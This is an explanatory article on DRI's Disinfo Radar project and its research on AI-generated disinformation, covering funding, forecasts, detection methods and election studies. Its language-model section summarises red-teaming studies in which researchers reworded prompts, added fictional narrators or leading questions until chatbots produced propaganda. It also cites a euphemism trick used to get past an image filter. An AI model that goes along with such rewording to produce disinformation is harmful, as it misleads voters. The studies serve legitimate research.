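# Disinfo Radar: Democracy Reporting International's work on AI and disinformation

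## What Disinfo Radar is, who pays for it and how it works

Disinfo Radar was a research project on new disinformation technology. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit in Berlin, ran it in 2022 and 2023 with funding from the German Federal Foreign Office. DRI's researchers looked for technologies and methods that people could use to deceive the public online, and tried to describe them before they became common. They published reports and short warning papers, built an online registry of threats and started a yearly conference, DisinfoCon.

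Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive, while misinformation is false content produced or spread without that intent. A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong election date produces misinformation. A campaigner who knowingly posts the wrong date to keep opposing voters at home is spreading disinformation.

Democracy Reporting International (DRI) works on elections, courts, local government and public debate. Its *Annual Report 2023* (2025) lists about 80 staff and a presence in eight countries, and describes DRI's aim as getting policymakers "to act before emerging concerns become pressing problems". In 2020, DRI published papers on deepfakes, which are video, images or audio made or altered with AI so that someone appears to say or do something they did not.

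*Introducing Disinfo Radar*, DRI's launch text for the project, argues that responses to disinformation "remain reactive" and that online platforms watch only the places where disinformation is most obvious. DRI proposed to look at technologies still in development and at isolated cases in obscure parts of the internet, on the theory that "today's outliers will shape tomorrow's democratic discourse". Some will, but most presumably won't, so a project like this has to choose which ones to follow. It can fail by missing a threat or by raising the alarm about one that never arrives.

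### Tools, tactics and narratives

DRI sorted its findings into tools (the technology that makes the content), tactics (the methods that spread it) and narratives (what the content tells people, called "stories" in the launch text). DRI's *New Report*, which announced the project's first long report, *On the Radar*, gives examples of tools and tactics. The tools it lists are all synthetic media (AI-generated images, audio, video and text). The tactics include setting up fake news outlets, getting false social media posts into news stories, coordinating posts of the same material across several platforms, and manipulating the algorithms that recommend content.

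Brazil's 2022 election, which DRI covered that year, shows how tools, tactics and narratives fit together. The tool was basic video editing, which people used to cut short clips out of longer videos so that the context disappeared. Such clips are cheapfakes, meaning media falsified by simple means such as cropping, slowing down or a false caption. The tactic was to take the clips from YouTube and share them through WhatsApp. The narratives were false stories about the election. One was that the vote had been stolen, which the protesters who stormed Brazil's Congress on 8 January 2023 also claimed.

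Splitting a case up like this is useful mainly because a different party is responsible for each part. A tool's developer can restrict it and a platform can make a tactic harder to use, but neither can do much about a story people want to believe. The split also shows how little of a campaign may depend on new technology. A cloned voice could replace the clipped video without changing the other two parts.

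### The threat registry

The registry was supposed to be the radar itself. Democracy Reporting International (DRI) launched it as an "interactive online resource". Later, at a meeting in May 2023, DRI described it in more technical terms as a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) that "aims to identify new disinformation technologies at an early stage" through automated text analysis.

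The Bundestag's *Strategische Kommunikation des Auswärtigen Amts und Förderung des Deutschlandbildes im Ausland* (2024) describes more clearly what the program read. It contains questions that members from Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right opposition party, put to the government in December 2024 about the Foreign Office's communication work, along with the answers. Citing the project's website, the AfD members described a tool that followed disinformation experts' daily discussions on social media and picked out new tactical trends. When they asked where the data came from, they also named Bellingcat, EU DisinfoLab and the Atlantic Council, three organisations that investigate disinformation.

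The system seems to have collected what specialists were writing, used a classifier to flag texts that appeared to concern a new technology or tactic, and fed the results to a public website. *DisinfoRadar II*, DRI's project page for 2023, describes the website as presenting "forecasted disinformation threats" under the three headings. None of these accounts explains who or what decided which flagged texts deserved an entry, what an entry contained, or how often the classifier was wrong.

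If the AfD members described the registry correctly, it scanned the people who study disinformation rather than disinformation itself. That is a sensible way to save effort, but it limits how early the warning can be. A ministry or newsroom might learn of a technique sooner than it otherwise would, but the specialists would already know about it. *Going Beyond the Radar*, DRI's announcement of the project's second long report, calls the registry an "innovative early detection method" but gives no example of a threat that the registry detected first.

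There is also little sign that anyone relied on the tool. Asked whether it helped the Foreign Office detect disinformation, the government replied that the ministry did not use it and knew of no use by others. The government also described its 2023 grant as paying for a conference, publications and media work, and did not list the registry among the results. The AfD's question still linked to the website's page on tactics in late 2024. DRI's 2025 conference site does not point to the registry, and it is uncertain whether the registry is still online in 2026.

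### Reports, briefs and meetings

The project produced mostly written work, and DRI planned to publish a long report twice a year. *On the Radar* surveyed the whole field, while *What a Pixel Can Tell* dealt with AI-generated images. *Going Beyond the Radar* presented case studies from Brazil, Taiwan, Kenya, Sweden and Finland, and gave as much space to local countermeasures as to threats.

DRI warned that foreign influence operations had begun to disguise themselves as domestic institutions, including influencers, junk news sites and polling companies. It also warned that as states become harder to fool, the people behind these operations look for groups at the edge of society, such as immigrants and ethnic minorities in the Finnish case. Its lessons about solutions are less specific. DRI recommended starting early, even in early childhood education, and found citizens willing to take up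 new countermeasures. It also concluded that more diverse alliances produce more innovative solutions, which reads more like a belief than something five case studies could establish.

The Rapid Response Briefs were short papers on one new technology or tactic each, with recommendations. DRI's *Early warning of latest disinformation trends* presents the first five, all from 2022. Three concerned generative AI:

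- Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It is an open model, one that anyone can download and run outside its developer's control. DRI's briefs use the term "open-source".
- The text-to-video generators that Meta and Google had just announced.
- ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to generate text. DRI worried about answers that mix true and false information. A false statement that such a model generates and presents as fact is now usually called a hallucination.

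The other two had little or nothing to do with AI. One was the brief on WhatsApp in Brazil, which cited a Reuters Institute poll in which 53% of Brazilians said they trusted news they received on the service. The other dealt with faith-based mobile apps, which spread while the pandemic kept congregations at home. Investigations had found that many of these apps collected sensitive information and sold it on, with Facebook and government counterterrorism agencies among the recipients. DRI argued that such data lets someone package disinformation as advertising and aim it at the people most likely to respond. That is plausible, but the brief is mainly about privacy, since DRI summarised evidence of data sales and didn't identify any disinformation campaign that had used the data.

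In 2023 Disinfo Radar narrowed its scope to AI. According to the annual report, the team had spent 2022 explaining and mapping the risks of emerging technologies, and spent 2023 observing their impact "as they exploded into the mainstream". It published five more briefs, on subjects from open language models to how Russia and China deal with AI tools at home, and a guide to detecting AI-generated content. The project was founded because others were reacting too late, but by its second year it was largely reacting too. Chatbots and image generators spread so fast after November 2022 that it is hard to see what else it could have done.

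DRI used the meetings partly to test this work on other specialists. *DisinfoRadar*, DRI's project page for 2022, lists one working group of ten experts from the field, academia and government. In 2023 DRI replaced it with four sessions whose members changed each time. In August the participants criticised a draft of the detection guide. In October they discussed what researchers may legally collect from platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that makes very large platforms and search engines assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections. The December session covered how civil society groups could build a case that a platform had broken that law.

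DisinfoCon was the public side of Disinfo Radar. The first conference, held in Berlin on 6 December 2022, brought together officials, researchers and the companies whose products were under discussion. DRI's programme, *DisinfoCon*, lists a head of regulatory policy from Microsoft and an Adobe representative who presented the Content Authenticity Initiative. The initiative promotes provenance, a verifiable record of where a piece of media came from and how it was changed. Metadata or a watermark can carry this record.

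The second conference, in September 2023, was almost entirely about AI. According to DRI's *DisinfoCon* summary, Renana Keydar of the Hebrew University argued that generative AI could help democracy by explaining policies in simple terms, translating them and exposing media bias. Pegah Maham of the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung answered that the incentives matter more than the possibilities, since many politicians would use AI disinformation without qualms if it won them an election. Attendance is unclear, because the annual report lists over 300 online attendees and 40 in the room on one page and 546 participants on the next.

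### The Foreign Office's money

DRI lists the project as two phases, one for 2022 and one for 2023, with the Foreign Office as the only donor for each. Neither project page gives an amount, but the AfD members cited €340,000 for 2023, a figure they took from an annex to an earlier government answer.

The Disinfo Radar grant was about a tenth of what the Foreign Office gave Democracy Reporting International (DRI) in 2023, and about 5% of DRI's total income that year. DRI reports that the ministry gave it €3,160,464, or 47% of its income. The EU gave 26%, the second-largest share, and Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation that later supported DRI's chatbot studies, gave 8%.

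This funding matters for a project that gives advice on regulation, because an organisation that gets nearly half its income from one ministry has a reason not to annoy it, whichever project the money is for. Disinfo Radar's papers carry a notice that their contents need not reflect the ministry's position, which clarifies who is responsible for the text but doesn't reduce DRI's dependence on the ministry. The EU's share of the funding raises the same problem and is more closely tied to Disinfo Radar's subject, because DRI was also co-chairing a working group on generative AI under the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation.

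Neither DRI's accounts nor the parliamentary papers show the Foreign Office changing a finding. The more realistic worry is that it influenced the choice of subjects, because it takes part in the contest that Disinfo Radar studied. Its director for strategic communication, Peter Ptassek, opened the first DisinfoCon, and at the second he explained how Germany was using its embassies to promote a pro-democratic narrative. Briefs on Russia and China suit such a funder, while a brief on Germany's own messaging would have been awkward. But several of the briefs concern American companies' products, and the one on Brazil concerns Brazilians misleading each other. A foreign ministry dictating the list would be unlikely to choose those subjects. Funding from technology companies, the obvious alternative, would have created a worse conflict of interest because the project addressed its recommendations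 to them.

The AfD raised a different objection, asking how the government could make sure that such monitoring did not restrict or defame legitimate opinion. The government replied that the work protects free expression from disinformation. The worry looks overstated for the registry, since its program reads experts' posts about new techniques rather than judging citizens' opinions. But state money for groups like DRI remains contested. Another set of AfD questions, *Förderung von Nichtregierungsorganisationen durch das Auswärtige Amt* (Frohnmaier, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), asked about ministry payments to more than a hundred named people and organisations, including DRI.

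By then the ministry's share had already shrunk. DRI's entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), lists about €1.9 million in combined grants from the Foreign Office and the German development agency GIZ for 2024, down from €3.2 million in 2023. The EU had become by far the larger source, at €3.9 million.

### After 2023

The last event that DRI labelled as part of Disinfo Radar in its write-up was a webinar on 14 December 2023, *2023's New Disinformation Trends and Technologies* (2023). The Foreign Office continued to fund related work under the name *Disrupt Disinfo*, a DRI project that ran from April to December 2024 and covered generative AI and language models. The name came from the hashtag of the earlier working groups.

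The Global Democracy Coalition's *DisinfoCon 2024*, a listing for the September 2024 conference, still used the old name. It described Disinfo Radar in the present tense, with the Foreign Office as funder, in wording close to the 2022 launch text. DRI's own account of the conference, *DisinfoCon 2024* (2024), does not mention the project, although DRI filed it under the Disinfo Radar tag on its website. The discussion had moved on to law, including the AI Act, the EU law on artificial intelligence, and its duties for general-purpose models and for marking synthetic content. DRI also used the conference to ask which of the earlier predictions had come true.

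The November 2025 conference had new partners. DRI's *DisinfoCon 2025* (2025) lists the Canadian embassy in Berlin and Alliance4Europe, a civil society network. It mentions neither Disinfo Radar nor the Foreign Office. DRI has listed no phase of the project after 2023, and the 2024 listing, which uses the present tense, looks like old text that nobody updated. As of 2026, Disinfo Radar appears to have ended, although DisinfoCon, which was part of it, has continued.

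## Its forecasts about synthetic images, video and voices

Disinfo Radar made its first forecasts in June 2022, when few people had used an image generator. Democracy Reporting International's *Tools, tactics, stories*, a summary of *On the Radar*, lists four:

- Machine-learning models would become easier to use.
- The quality of synthetic media would improve across the board.
- People would combine several synthetic tools.
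- Campaigns would rely on real people to spread their content instead of inauthentic accounts.

The first two forecasts were fairly safe because both trends were already under way. The other two concerned how campaigns would behave and could more easily have turned out wrong. All four are hard to score because none included a date or a measure.

### The threat from generated images

Three months later, Böswald and Almeida Saab (2022), in *What a Pixel Can Tell*, examined one technology, text-to-image generation. They did desk research and interviewed eight experts from five countries between 4 and 25 July 2022. The experts worked at universities, think tanks, a broadcaster, a human rights group, NATO's communications centre and the European Commission. Böswald and Almeida Saab had also wanted to interview people from technology companies, but the eight institutions they list include none.

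The generators that worried them most, such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen, are diffusion models. To build one, developers take a huge collection of captioned pictures and gradually add noise, a speckle like the grain in film photographs, to each until almost nothing else is left. They then train a neural network to reverse the process. When a user types a description, the network starts with random noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the description, until a picture emerges. The network also learns how objects relate to each other, so it can draw a polar bear playing a bass.

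Deepfakes at the time altered existing footage, whereas a diffusion model lets someone with a false story generate a picture to fit it. When Coda Story interviewed Almeida Saab about the report, her nightmare scenario was a false headline and an invented article, with a generated image that seems to prove both.

Even so, she and Böswald did not expect generated images to feature in disinformation campaigns in the short term. The experts agreed almost unanimously that the current threats were generated text and cheapfakes. In one cheapfake from April 2022, someone put the BBC's logo on a video that blamed Ukraine for the missile attack on Kramatorsk railway station. Influence operations have to move fast, and a convincing generated image still took time and skill. The models also made mistakes that showed their images were fake. And people who could already fool the public with a clipped video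 had little reason to learn a harder technique.

Böswald and Almeida Saab saw a larger threat in the long term. All eight experts thought campaigns would eventually combine several kinds of synthetic media, but they were very unsure when this would happen. The report lists seven conditions that would raise the danger instead of giving a date.

| Condition | What would raise the danger |
| --- | --- |
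| Cost | Generating an image becomes easier than doctoring audio or making a deepfake |
| Time | Models improve and move on to video, audio and 3D |
| Access | Anyone can use the best models, in many languages |
| Self-regulation | Open models appear without the content rules that companies apply to their own |
| Resources | Makers of copycat models get enough data and money, or authoritarian states train their own |
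| Detection | Fakes become too numerous for forensic experts to check |
| Public resilience | People trust social media more than they would a tabloid |

By 2026 the conditions on cost, time and access clearly hold, but public resilience is harder to judge. *The Generative AI Factor at the Ballot Box* (Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón, 2024), DRI's review of the 2024 European elections, cites a German survey in which only 8% of respondents could identify a realistic AI picture of a person who didn't exist. That survey tested whether people could spot a fake by looking at it, and someone who can't may still distrust an anonymous post.

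The report also describes four scenarios. In the first, a campaign generates pictures as evidence for its claims. Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, one of the eight experts, thought a realistic image of a politician in an incriminating situation would persuade people more than a written accusation. But he suspected the difference might be smaller than expected, because false text affects readers even without a picture.

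The second scenario is about hiding the truth. A campaign can bury a real story under fakes, and someone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as synthetic. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of this excuse the liar's dividend. The liar doesn't need to use AI, as long as the public knows that convincing fakes exist. This is a problem for anyone who warns the public about fakes, including DRI, because each warning also makes the excuse more believable.

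In the third scenario, people may assume that anything without a warning label is true, or see so many labels that they doubt everything. In the fourth, campaigns test their material on small platforms with few moderators.

### When the safeguards went

One of the seven conditions was met before the report was published. During the July interviews, the best generators were available only to selected users, and OpenAI prohibited political content. Users could get around the filters, for example by asking for a dog lying in red liquid instead of blood. Böswald and Almeida Saab warned that the threat would "become more real" once open models without moderation emerged, and they pointed to Stable Diffusion.

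People were already misusing Stable Diffusion. The OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022), an incident report dated 24 August, describes fake celebrity nudes and realistic fake photos, and notes that Reddit had banned several forums for sharing such images. In Rapid Response Brief 1, Democracy Reporting International treated the model as the case the earlier report had warned about. Stable Diffusion did not stop users from making racist or sexually explicit images or from defaming public figures.

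*Synthetic Media Exposed* (Beyer, Almeida Saab and Böswald, 2023), the project's detection guide, recalls that when DRI asked an image generator for pictures of Joe Biden's arrest, the results were blurred and out of proportion. The generator's lack of safeguards did harm from the start, but the first victims were people depicted in fake pornography. Convincing political fakes became possible only when image quality improved.

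Synthetic images of the kind Disinfo Radar forecast appeared within a few years. *A pro-Russia disinformation campaign is using free AI tools* (2025) describes researchers' analysis of fake images from a campaign called Overload, some of which appeared to show Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris. A detection tool gave a 99% likelihood that a number of them came from Flux AI, a generator made by a German company whose founders had worked at Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. The detector's score makes the match with Flux likely but not certain.

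### Video and voices

DRI applied the same reasoning to video in Rapid Response Brief 4, on Meta's Make-A-Video and Google's Imagen Video. Neither could produce realistic footage yet, but DRI expected video generators to improve with every release, as image generators had, and possibly flood the internet with false clips and memes. The quality of generated video has since improved as DRI expected.

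Voice cloning was more advanced. In *The Sound of Deceit*, Heikal distinguishes it from synthetic speech in general, which need not sound like a particular person. A neural network first analyses recordings of the target and picks out features such as pronunciation, timbre and rhythm. Together these form a speaker profile, which distinguishes the target's voice from others. The user then trains a model to convert typed text or another person's speech into that voice.

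Heikal worried that people would use cloned voices for fraud, false endorsements and fake news clips, and pair them with language models to produce these in bulk. She thought well-known people were most at risk because an accurate clone needed a lot of recorded speech. But other people were already becoming vulnerable too, since in January 2023 Microsoft researchers had presented VALL-E, a model that could imitate a voice from a three-second sample. Heikal proposed that AI companies require a person's consent before anyone trains a model on their speaker profile, but nobody can enforce this on an open model.

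Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón describe a fake France 24 report from February 2024 in which a presenter appeared to announce that Emmanuel Macron had cancelled a trip to Kyiv because Ukraine planned to assassinate him. The makers cloned the presenter's voice and passed the clip off as a recording of a television screen, probably to hide its poor quality. It went from pro-Russian Telegram groups to the newspaper Izvestia, and drew significant attention after the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev shared it. This fits two of the forecasts from June 2022, because the makers combined a synthetic voice with a simple trick and a real person did much of the spreading.

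### How to spot a fake

*Synthetic Media Exposed*, from October 2023, was DRI's practical response. Beyer and colleagues interviewed five experts and explained five methods of detection.

The first is to look for visual glitches. They told readers to zoom in on hands, teeth, ears and the frames of glasses, to compare shadows with the light source, and to read any lettering. In video, they suggested watching the lips, blinking and reflections. A glitch showed that a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon in May 2023 was fake, because a fence seemed to merge with the barriers, but the US stock market still dipped.

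Beyer and colleagues warned that such errors might vanish, and many have. *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025), by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, explains that newer generators can draw symmetrical glasses and believable backgrounds, and that OpenAI had made progress on misspelt lettering. The lab recommended looking for subtler signs, such as cinematic lighting, flawless skin and irregular patterns in fabric, but good studio portraits also have cinematic lighting and flawless skin. In 2026 a six-fingered hand is still strong evidence of a fake, but an image with normal hands may also be fake.

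Metadata, the information stored inside a file, can also give clues to the file's origin. A photo from a camera usually records the camera model, the aperture and the time, while a generated one often has only basic details such as its size. In 2022 EU DisinfoLab used metadata to investigate Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that cloned the websites of real newspapers. The campaign's videos came from computers with Russian language settings, one of which was set to a Siberian time zone. But most social media platforms delete metadata from shared content, and a skilled forger can change it. Beyer and colleagues also suggested that a batch of files with nearly the same timestamp could point to AI, but a photographer can produce the same pattern by holding down the shutter button.

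AI detectors are programs that learn to distinguish real from synthetic material. Some look for regular patterns in an image's fine detail. Intel's FakeCatcher looks for the faint changes of colour that a heartbeat causes in a face, and its developers claimed 96% accuracy, which DRI couldn't check. In DRI's own trials, one detector gave a crude Stable Diffusion picture a 54% probability of being artificial. A tool from the voice company ElevenLabs gave a 98% likelihood that audio from the company's own software was synthetic, but missed a fake from another system. These trials used very few files, so they reveal little about error rates, but they do show that a detector can fail on material from an unfamiliar generator, which is the main weakness. Detectors can also fail when a picture has been cropped or shrunk.

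Hashing turns a file into a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A newsroom can publish the code of its original footage so that others can check whether a copy is identical. Hashing doesn't detect AI, however. It can't identify a file that nobody has registered, and a genuine file's code changes even when a platform harmlessly recompresses it.

Watermarking puts a hidden signal into the content itself. An image generator might slightly shift the colour of every tenth pixel, or a language model might use certain words slightly more often than chance would predict. One version of the text method needs about 800 words to work, which rules out most social media posts. People can retrain open models, so Beyer and colleagues were too confident that a watermark placed in the training data could not be stripped out. Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón point out that users can also remove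 invisible markers from the finished files. Watermarking also depends on developers choosing to add it.

The checks that work best on 2026 media mostly don't depend on how the picture looks. A reverse image search can find an older original, which also exposes cheapfakes. Journalists can ask who posted a clip first and whether anyone else filmed the event. They can also compare accounts. Midjourney, a popular image generator, produces four pictures at a time, so DFRLab's researchers looked for near-identical faces on supposedly unrelated profiles. A surviving watermark or provenance record is also good evidence. A single unmarked clip from an unknown account remains hard to judge. The NGO AI Forensics combined manual review with several tools, and its head of research told DRI that even this gave no "final answer".

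### What happened in elections

DRI tested its own warnings in its review of the 2024 European elections, which was funded by the Kofi Annan Foundation and separate from Disinfo Radar. Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón asked researchers in eight EU countries who had used generative AI and why. They found no significant, widespread use. Most of the cases they found were synthetic images, often from far-right parties in France, Germany and Italy. AI Forensics counted 51 instances in France in May and June, and another group found 19 posts by Matteo Salvini and his party, Lega, in Italy. These parties had promised in April to label such content but mostly didn't.

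Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón declined to estimate the exact level of use because even the platforms struggle to recognise AI content. Their count includes only what researchers could recognise, so it may leave out convincing fakes. Fact-checkers would probably have noticed a fake that reached millions of voters, though, so the finding is stronger evidence against a deception on that scale than against many small ones.

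Much of the material also differed from what DRI had feared. One Lega image portrayed Europe as a pregnant Jesus Christ and was not meant to be mistaken for a photograph. Similarly, DFRLab found generated pictures of protesters with Russian flags in Kenya in 2024, which apparently served to illustrate a smear without passing as real. Regional branches of the AfD came closer to deception with pictures of invented young people explaining why they supported the party.

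The forecast that real people would replace inauthentic accounts was the least accurate. Politicians such as Salvini and Medvedev did spread synthetic media. But DFRLab describes an Israeli marketing firm that ran a network of more than 100 fake accounts with AI-generated faces, and other fake accounts that praised the president of the COP28 climate summit or attacked Moldova's government. Image generators made fake accounts cheaper to run, which gave campaigns a reason to keep them.

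Some people had expected the effects to be modest. In the Reuters Institute's 2023 article *Will AI-generated images create a new crisis for fact-checkers?*, the communication researcher Felix Simon predicted that people would become slightly more sceptical of all information, including trustworthy information, a mild form of the liar's dividend. Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, expected memes and gut reactions but not "anyone serious campaigning around fake images". His prediction held up fairly well in Europe in 2024 but badly in the United States in 2026.

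In early October 2026, Franz and Ridout (2026) gave an early count for the midterm campaign in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. By the middle of the month, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 ads, as Greenwood reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put the total at over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, with 90% of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups. The ratio is so high partly because the 2024 figure it implies is small, only about $60,000. Still, spending of $187 million shows that mainstream campaigns have adopted the technology.

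Not all of these ads were disinformation. The Wesleyan count includes any ad made at least partly with AI, and some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage. Others put opponents next to unpopular figures from their own party, such as Hillary Clinton, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). More than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

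The spending figures don't show whether any of this changed votes. A campaign pays for airtime whether or not it persuades anyone, and much of the money would presumably have gone to conventional ads otherwise. DFRLab wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear how audiences respond to AI-generated images. Thorsten Quandt, a communication professor whom DRI interviewed for the European review, doubted that generative AI would be a "game-changer" and thought trust in democracy and journalism mattered more. To measure an effect, researchers would have to show an AI-made ad to one group of voters and a conventional ad with the same message to a comparable group, then see whether their choices differed.

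## Its tests of language models and the chatbot studies that followed

The experts Disinfo Radar interviewed in July 2022 worried more about generated text than about generated images. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months later. In Rapid Response Brief 5, Democracy Reporting International (DRI) argued that the chatbot could change the "speed and richness" of online disinformation. DRI also worried that people asking honest questions might believe a wrong answer and pass it on.

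Disinfo Radar later tested how easily propagandists could misuse language models. DRI's two 2024 studies tested what voters would learn from asking chatbots. Stiftung Mercator supported those studies, which were not part of Disinfo Radar.

### Asking models for propaganda

In *From Prompt to Problematic*, Böswald and Saab tried in spring 2023 to get ChatGPT to write propaganda about Brazil, Ukraine and Germany, using a different language for each country. They used six prompts, and for most narratives they had to adjust a prompt up to four times before the safeguards failed. The texts mixed legitimate doubts with invented claims, so a reader who didn't know the subject could easily have believed them.

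In *ChatGPT vs. Bard*, Saab and Giannaccini then compared ChatGPT with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, using 20 prompts in four languages. Both chatbots debunked false claims at first. When the researchers asked for a finished piece of propaganda, ChatGPT produced it four times out of five, while Bard's safeguards failed only once. Neither chatbot would support the myth that vaccines cause autism or the "great replacement" conspiracy theory about immigration. Saab and Giannaccini thought this was because fact-checkers had written so much about both claims, giving the models more to learn from. The companies may also have trained their chatbots harder on the best-known conspiracy theories.

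In December 2023, Giannaccini and Kleineidam's *Open to misuse?* examined open models, which, unlike ChatGPT and Bard, often have no safeguards to get around. The researchers tested Dolly from the software company Databricks, Falcon from a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi and Zephyr from Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts thousands of models. They chose small versions with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and ran them on an online service for the price of a subscription.

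Giannaccini and Kleineidam asked directly for racist and conspiratorial content. They also reworded the requests, adding a fictional narrator, a context or a leading question to get past any safeguards. Neutral requests for ordinary information served as controls.

Dolly and Zephyr produced harmful text in response to every direct request. They also did so in all three cases when the researchers added a context or a leading question. When the prompt used a narrator, Dolly produced harmful text in two cases out of three and Zephyr in one. Zephyr's writing was better than Dolly's, especially in short posts, and it once attached a warning to its output. Falcon mostly repeated the request or gave confused answers, but it also produced some harmful text.

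Falcon's failures seem to come from a lack of ability more than from a safeguard. The developers of Dolly and Zephyr had fine-tuned them to answer requests, but Giannaccini and Kleineidam describe no such step for Falcon. A model without that training often continues the text it receives instead of answering.

The test is good evidence that two freely available models had no working safeguards, but not of much else. Each category had only three attempts, so the difference between Dolly and Zephyr on narrators is a single answer. Giannaccini and Kleineidam also don't report how the neutral answers compared with the harmful ones, although the controls were included for that comparison.

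A bigger gap is that DRI didn't give the same prompts to a closed model. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, judges open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add "beyond closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies". DRI had already got propaganda out of ChatGPT, so open models may mainly have spared a propagandist from rewording prompts. DRI also didn't show the texts to readers, so it couldn't measure whether they would spread or persuade anyone.

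### Was writing the hard part?

Nine months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, had questioned whether language models would make disinformation much worse. Someone had just leaked LLaMA, a model that Meta meant only for researchers, and many experts expected a wave of disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that lies were already very cheap to produce, so making them cheaper would not remove the real bottleneck. Slightly weaker open models had been available for years, and they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study, though they knew of many cases of students cheating and of spam websites. They added that they could be wrong, and that people should rethink the risk if no reports of malicious use appeared in the next few months.

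The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) described a campaign that used ChatGPT to turn pro-Ukraine Americans against Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation. Democracy Reporting International's *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025) reports that the Russian campaign Doppelganger filled fake American news sites with articles that a language model had rewritten or invented. OpenAI found a Russia-linked operation in which one user generated a profile picture for a fake American news channel and repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian.

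Propagandists do use these tools, but none of these cases shows that they reached a larger audience as a result, so the main part of the objection still holds. DRI itself wrote in its 2025 retrospective that coordinated and foreign campaigns "should not be overestimated".

The best reply is that language models make it easy to vary a message. Platforms can easily find a thousand accounts posting the same paragraph, but a model can reword it for each account. Saab and Giannaccini pointed out that a model can also imitate the language of a particular subculture. Conversation is an even stronger example. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a personal exchange can persuade far better than a single message, and called this probably the biggest threat from language models. Paying people to hold thousands of such conversations is expensive, so the cost of production is a bottleneck here. DRI's tests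 didn't cover conversation because the researchers asked for posts and articles.

The known cases also provide little evidence about open models in particular. OpenAI can see what its users do and ban them, but nobody can monitor a model running on a propagandist's own computer. More of the known cases will therefore involve ChatGPT, even if open models are just as popular with propagandists.

Tests from 2026 suggest that open models are still easier to misuse, though the divide between open and closed models is not clear-cut. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) compared eight models. An open model without its safety training produced false content in 80% of attempts, while closed models ranged from about 6% to 71%. The developer of a closed model can at least fix it for everyone. Researchers quoted in Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers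 warn* (2026) said criminals could also take over other people's computers running open models and use them for disinformation campaigns. Like DRI's brief, both sources are evidence of what people could do.

### What chatbots told European voters

Democracy Reporting International's *Are Chatbots Misinforming Us About the European Elections?* (2024) tested four chatbots with ten questions in each of ten languages, 400 questions in total, between 11 and 14 March 2024. Five questions were about electoral procedure: how to register at home, how to register from abroad, how to vote by post, when the results would come out and how to complain. The rest were about whether to vote, whether the election would be fair and which party to choose. The researchers worded the questions as an ordinary voter might, and some had a false premise, such as that postal voting was available in a country that doesn't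 allow it.

DRI graded the answers partly by the harm they could do. If a chatbot explained at length how to register and mentioned only at the end that registration is automatic, the answer still passed. If it never mentioned this, DRI marked it as partly wrong, because a voter might give up on a process that seemed too complicated. Vague answers passed if they contained no errors, so an answer rated "acceptable" was not necessarily useful.

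The chatbots mostly avoided taking sides on the political questions but did badly on questions about voting procedure. Gemini gave the wrong election day in four languages. Three chatbots explained how to vote by post in Portugal, where voters can't do so. When asked in Turkish about the European election, chatbots mixed in details of Turkey's elections.

DRI repeated the five procedural questions on 22 and 24 May for *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* (2024), replacing ChatGPT 3.5 with the new GPT-4o. The table gives both sets of results. The last column leaves out questions that a chatbot refused to answer.

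| Test | Chatbot | Questions | Answers given | Wrong or partly wrong | Share of questions | Share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Copilot | 100 | 100 | 27 | 27% | 27% |
| March | Gemini | 100 | 66 | 27 | 27% | 41% |
| March | ChatGPT 3.5 | 100 | 91 | 21 | 21% | 23% |
| March | GPT-4 | 100 | 98 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| May | Copilot | 50 | 30 | 11 | 22% | 37% |
| May | Gemini | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% | n/a |
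| May | GPT-4 | 50 | 49 | 14 | 28% | 29% |
| May | GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 12 | 24% | 24% |

In May, Copilot made fewer errors per question than either OpenAI model but more errors per answer, because it refused to answer more often. The first figure measures how often voters who ask a question will get an error, and the second measures how far they can trust an answer they receive.

DRI dropped the easier questions between March and May, so GPT-4 didn't necessarily get worse. Copilot's results on the five procedural questions asked in both months allow a fairer comparison. In March, it refused none of them and made 21 errors, an error rate of 42% per answer. It improved in May mostly because it answered less often. Its error rate per answer fell only to 37%, and with so few answers, that difference could be chance.

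In both studies, DRI analysed one answer per question in each language, and it warned that chatbots often give different answers when asked the same question again. After the first study came out, journalists ran a dozen similar tests for POLITICO's *AI chatbots spread falsehoods about the EU election, report finds*, and the chatbots either declined to answer or linked to EU websites. But the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections* (2024) confirmed the weakness on procedure. GPT-4o gave the wrong number of seats in two of four languages, and Perplexity, an AI search tool, wrongly suggested that Italians could vote for more than one party.

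### How the companies responded

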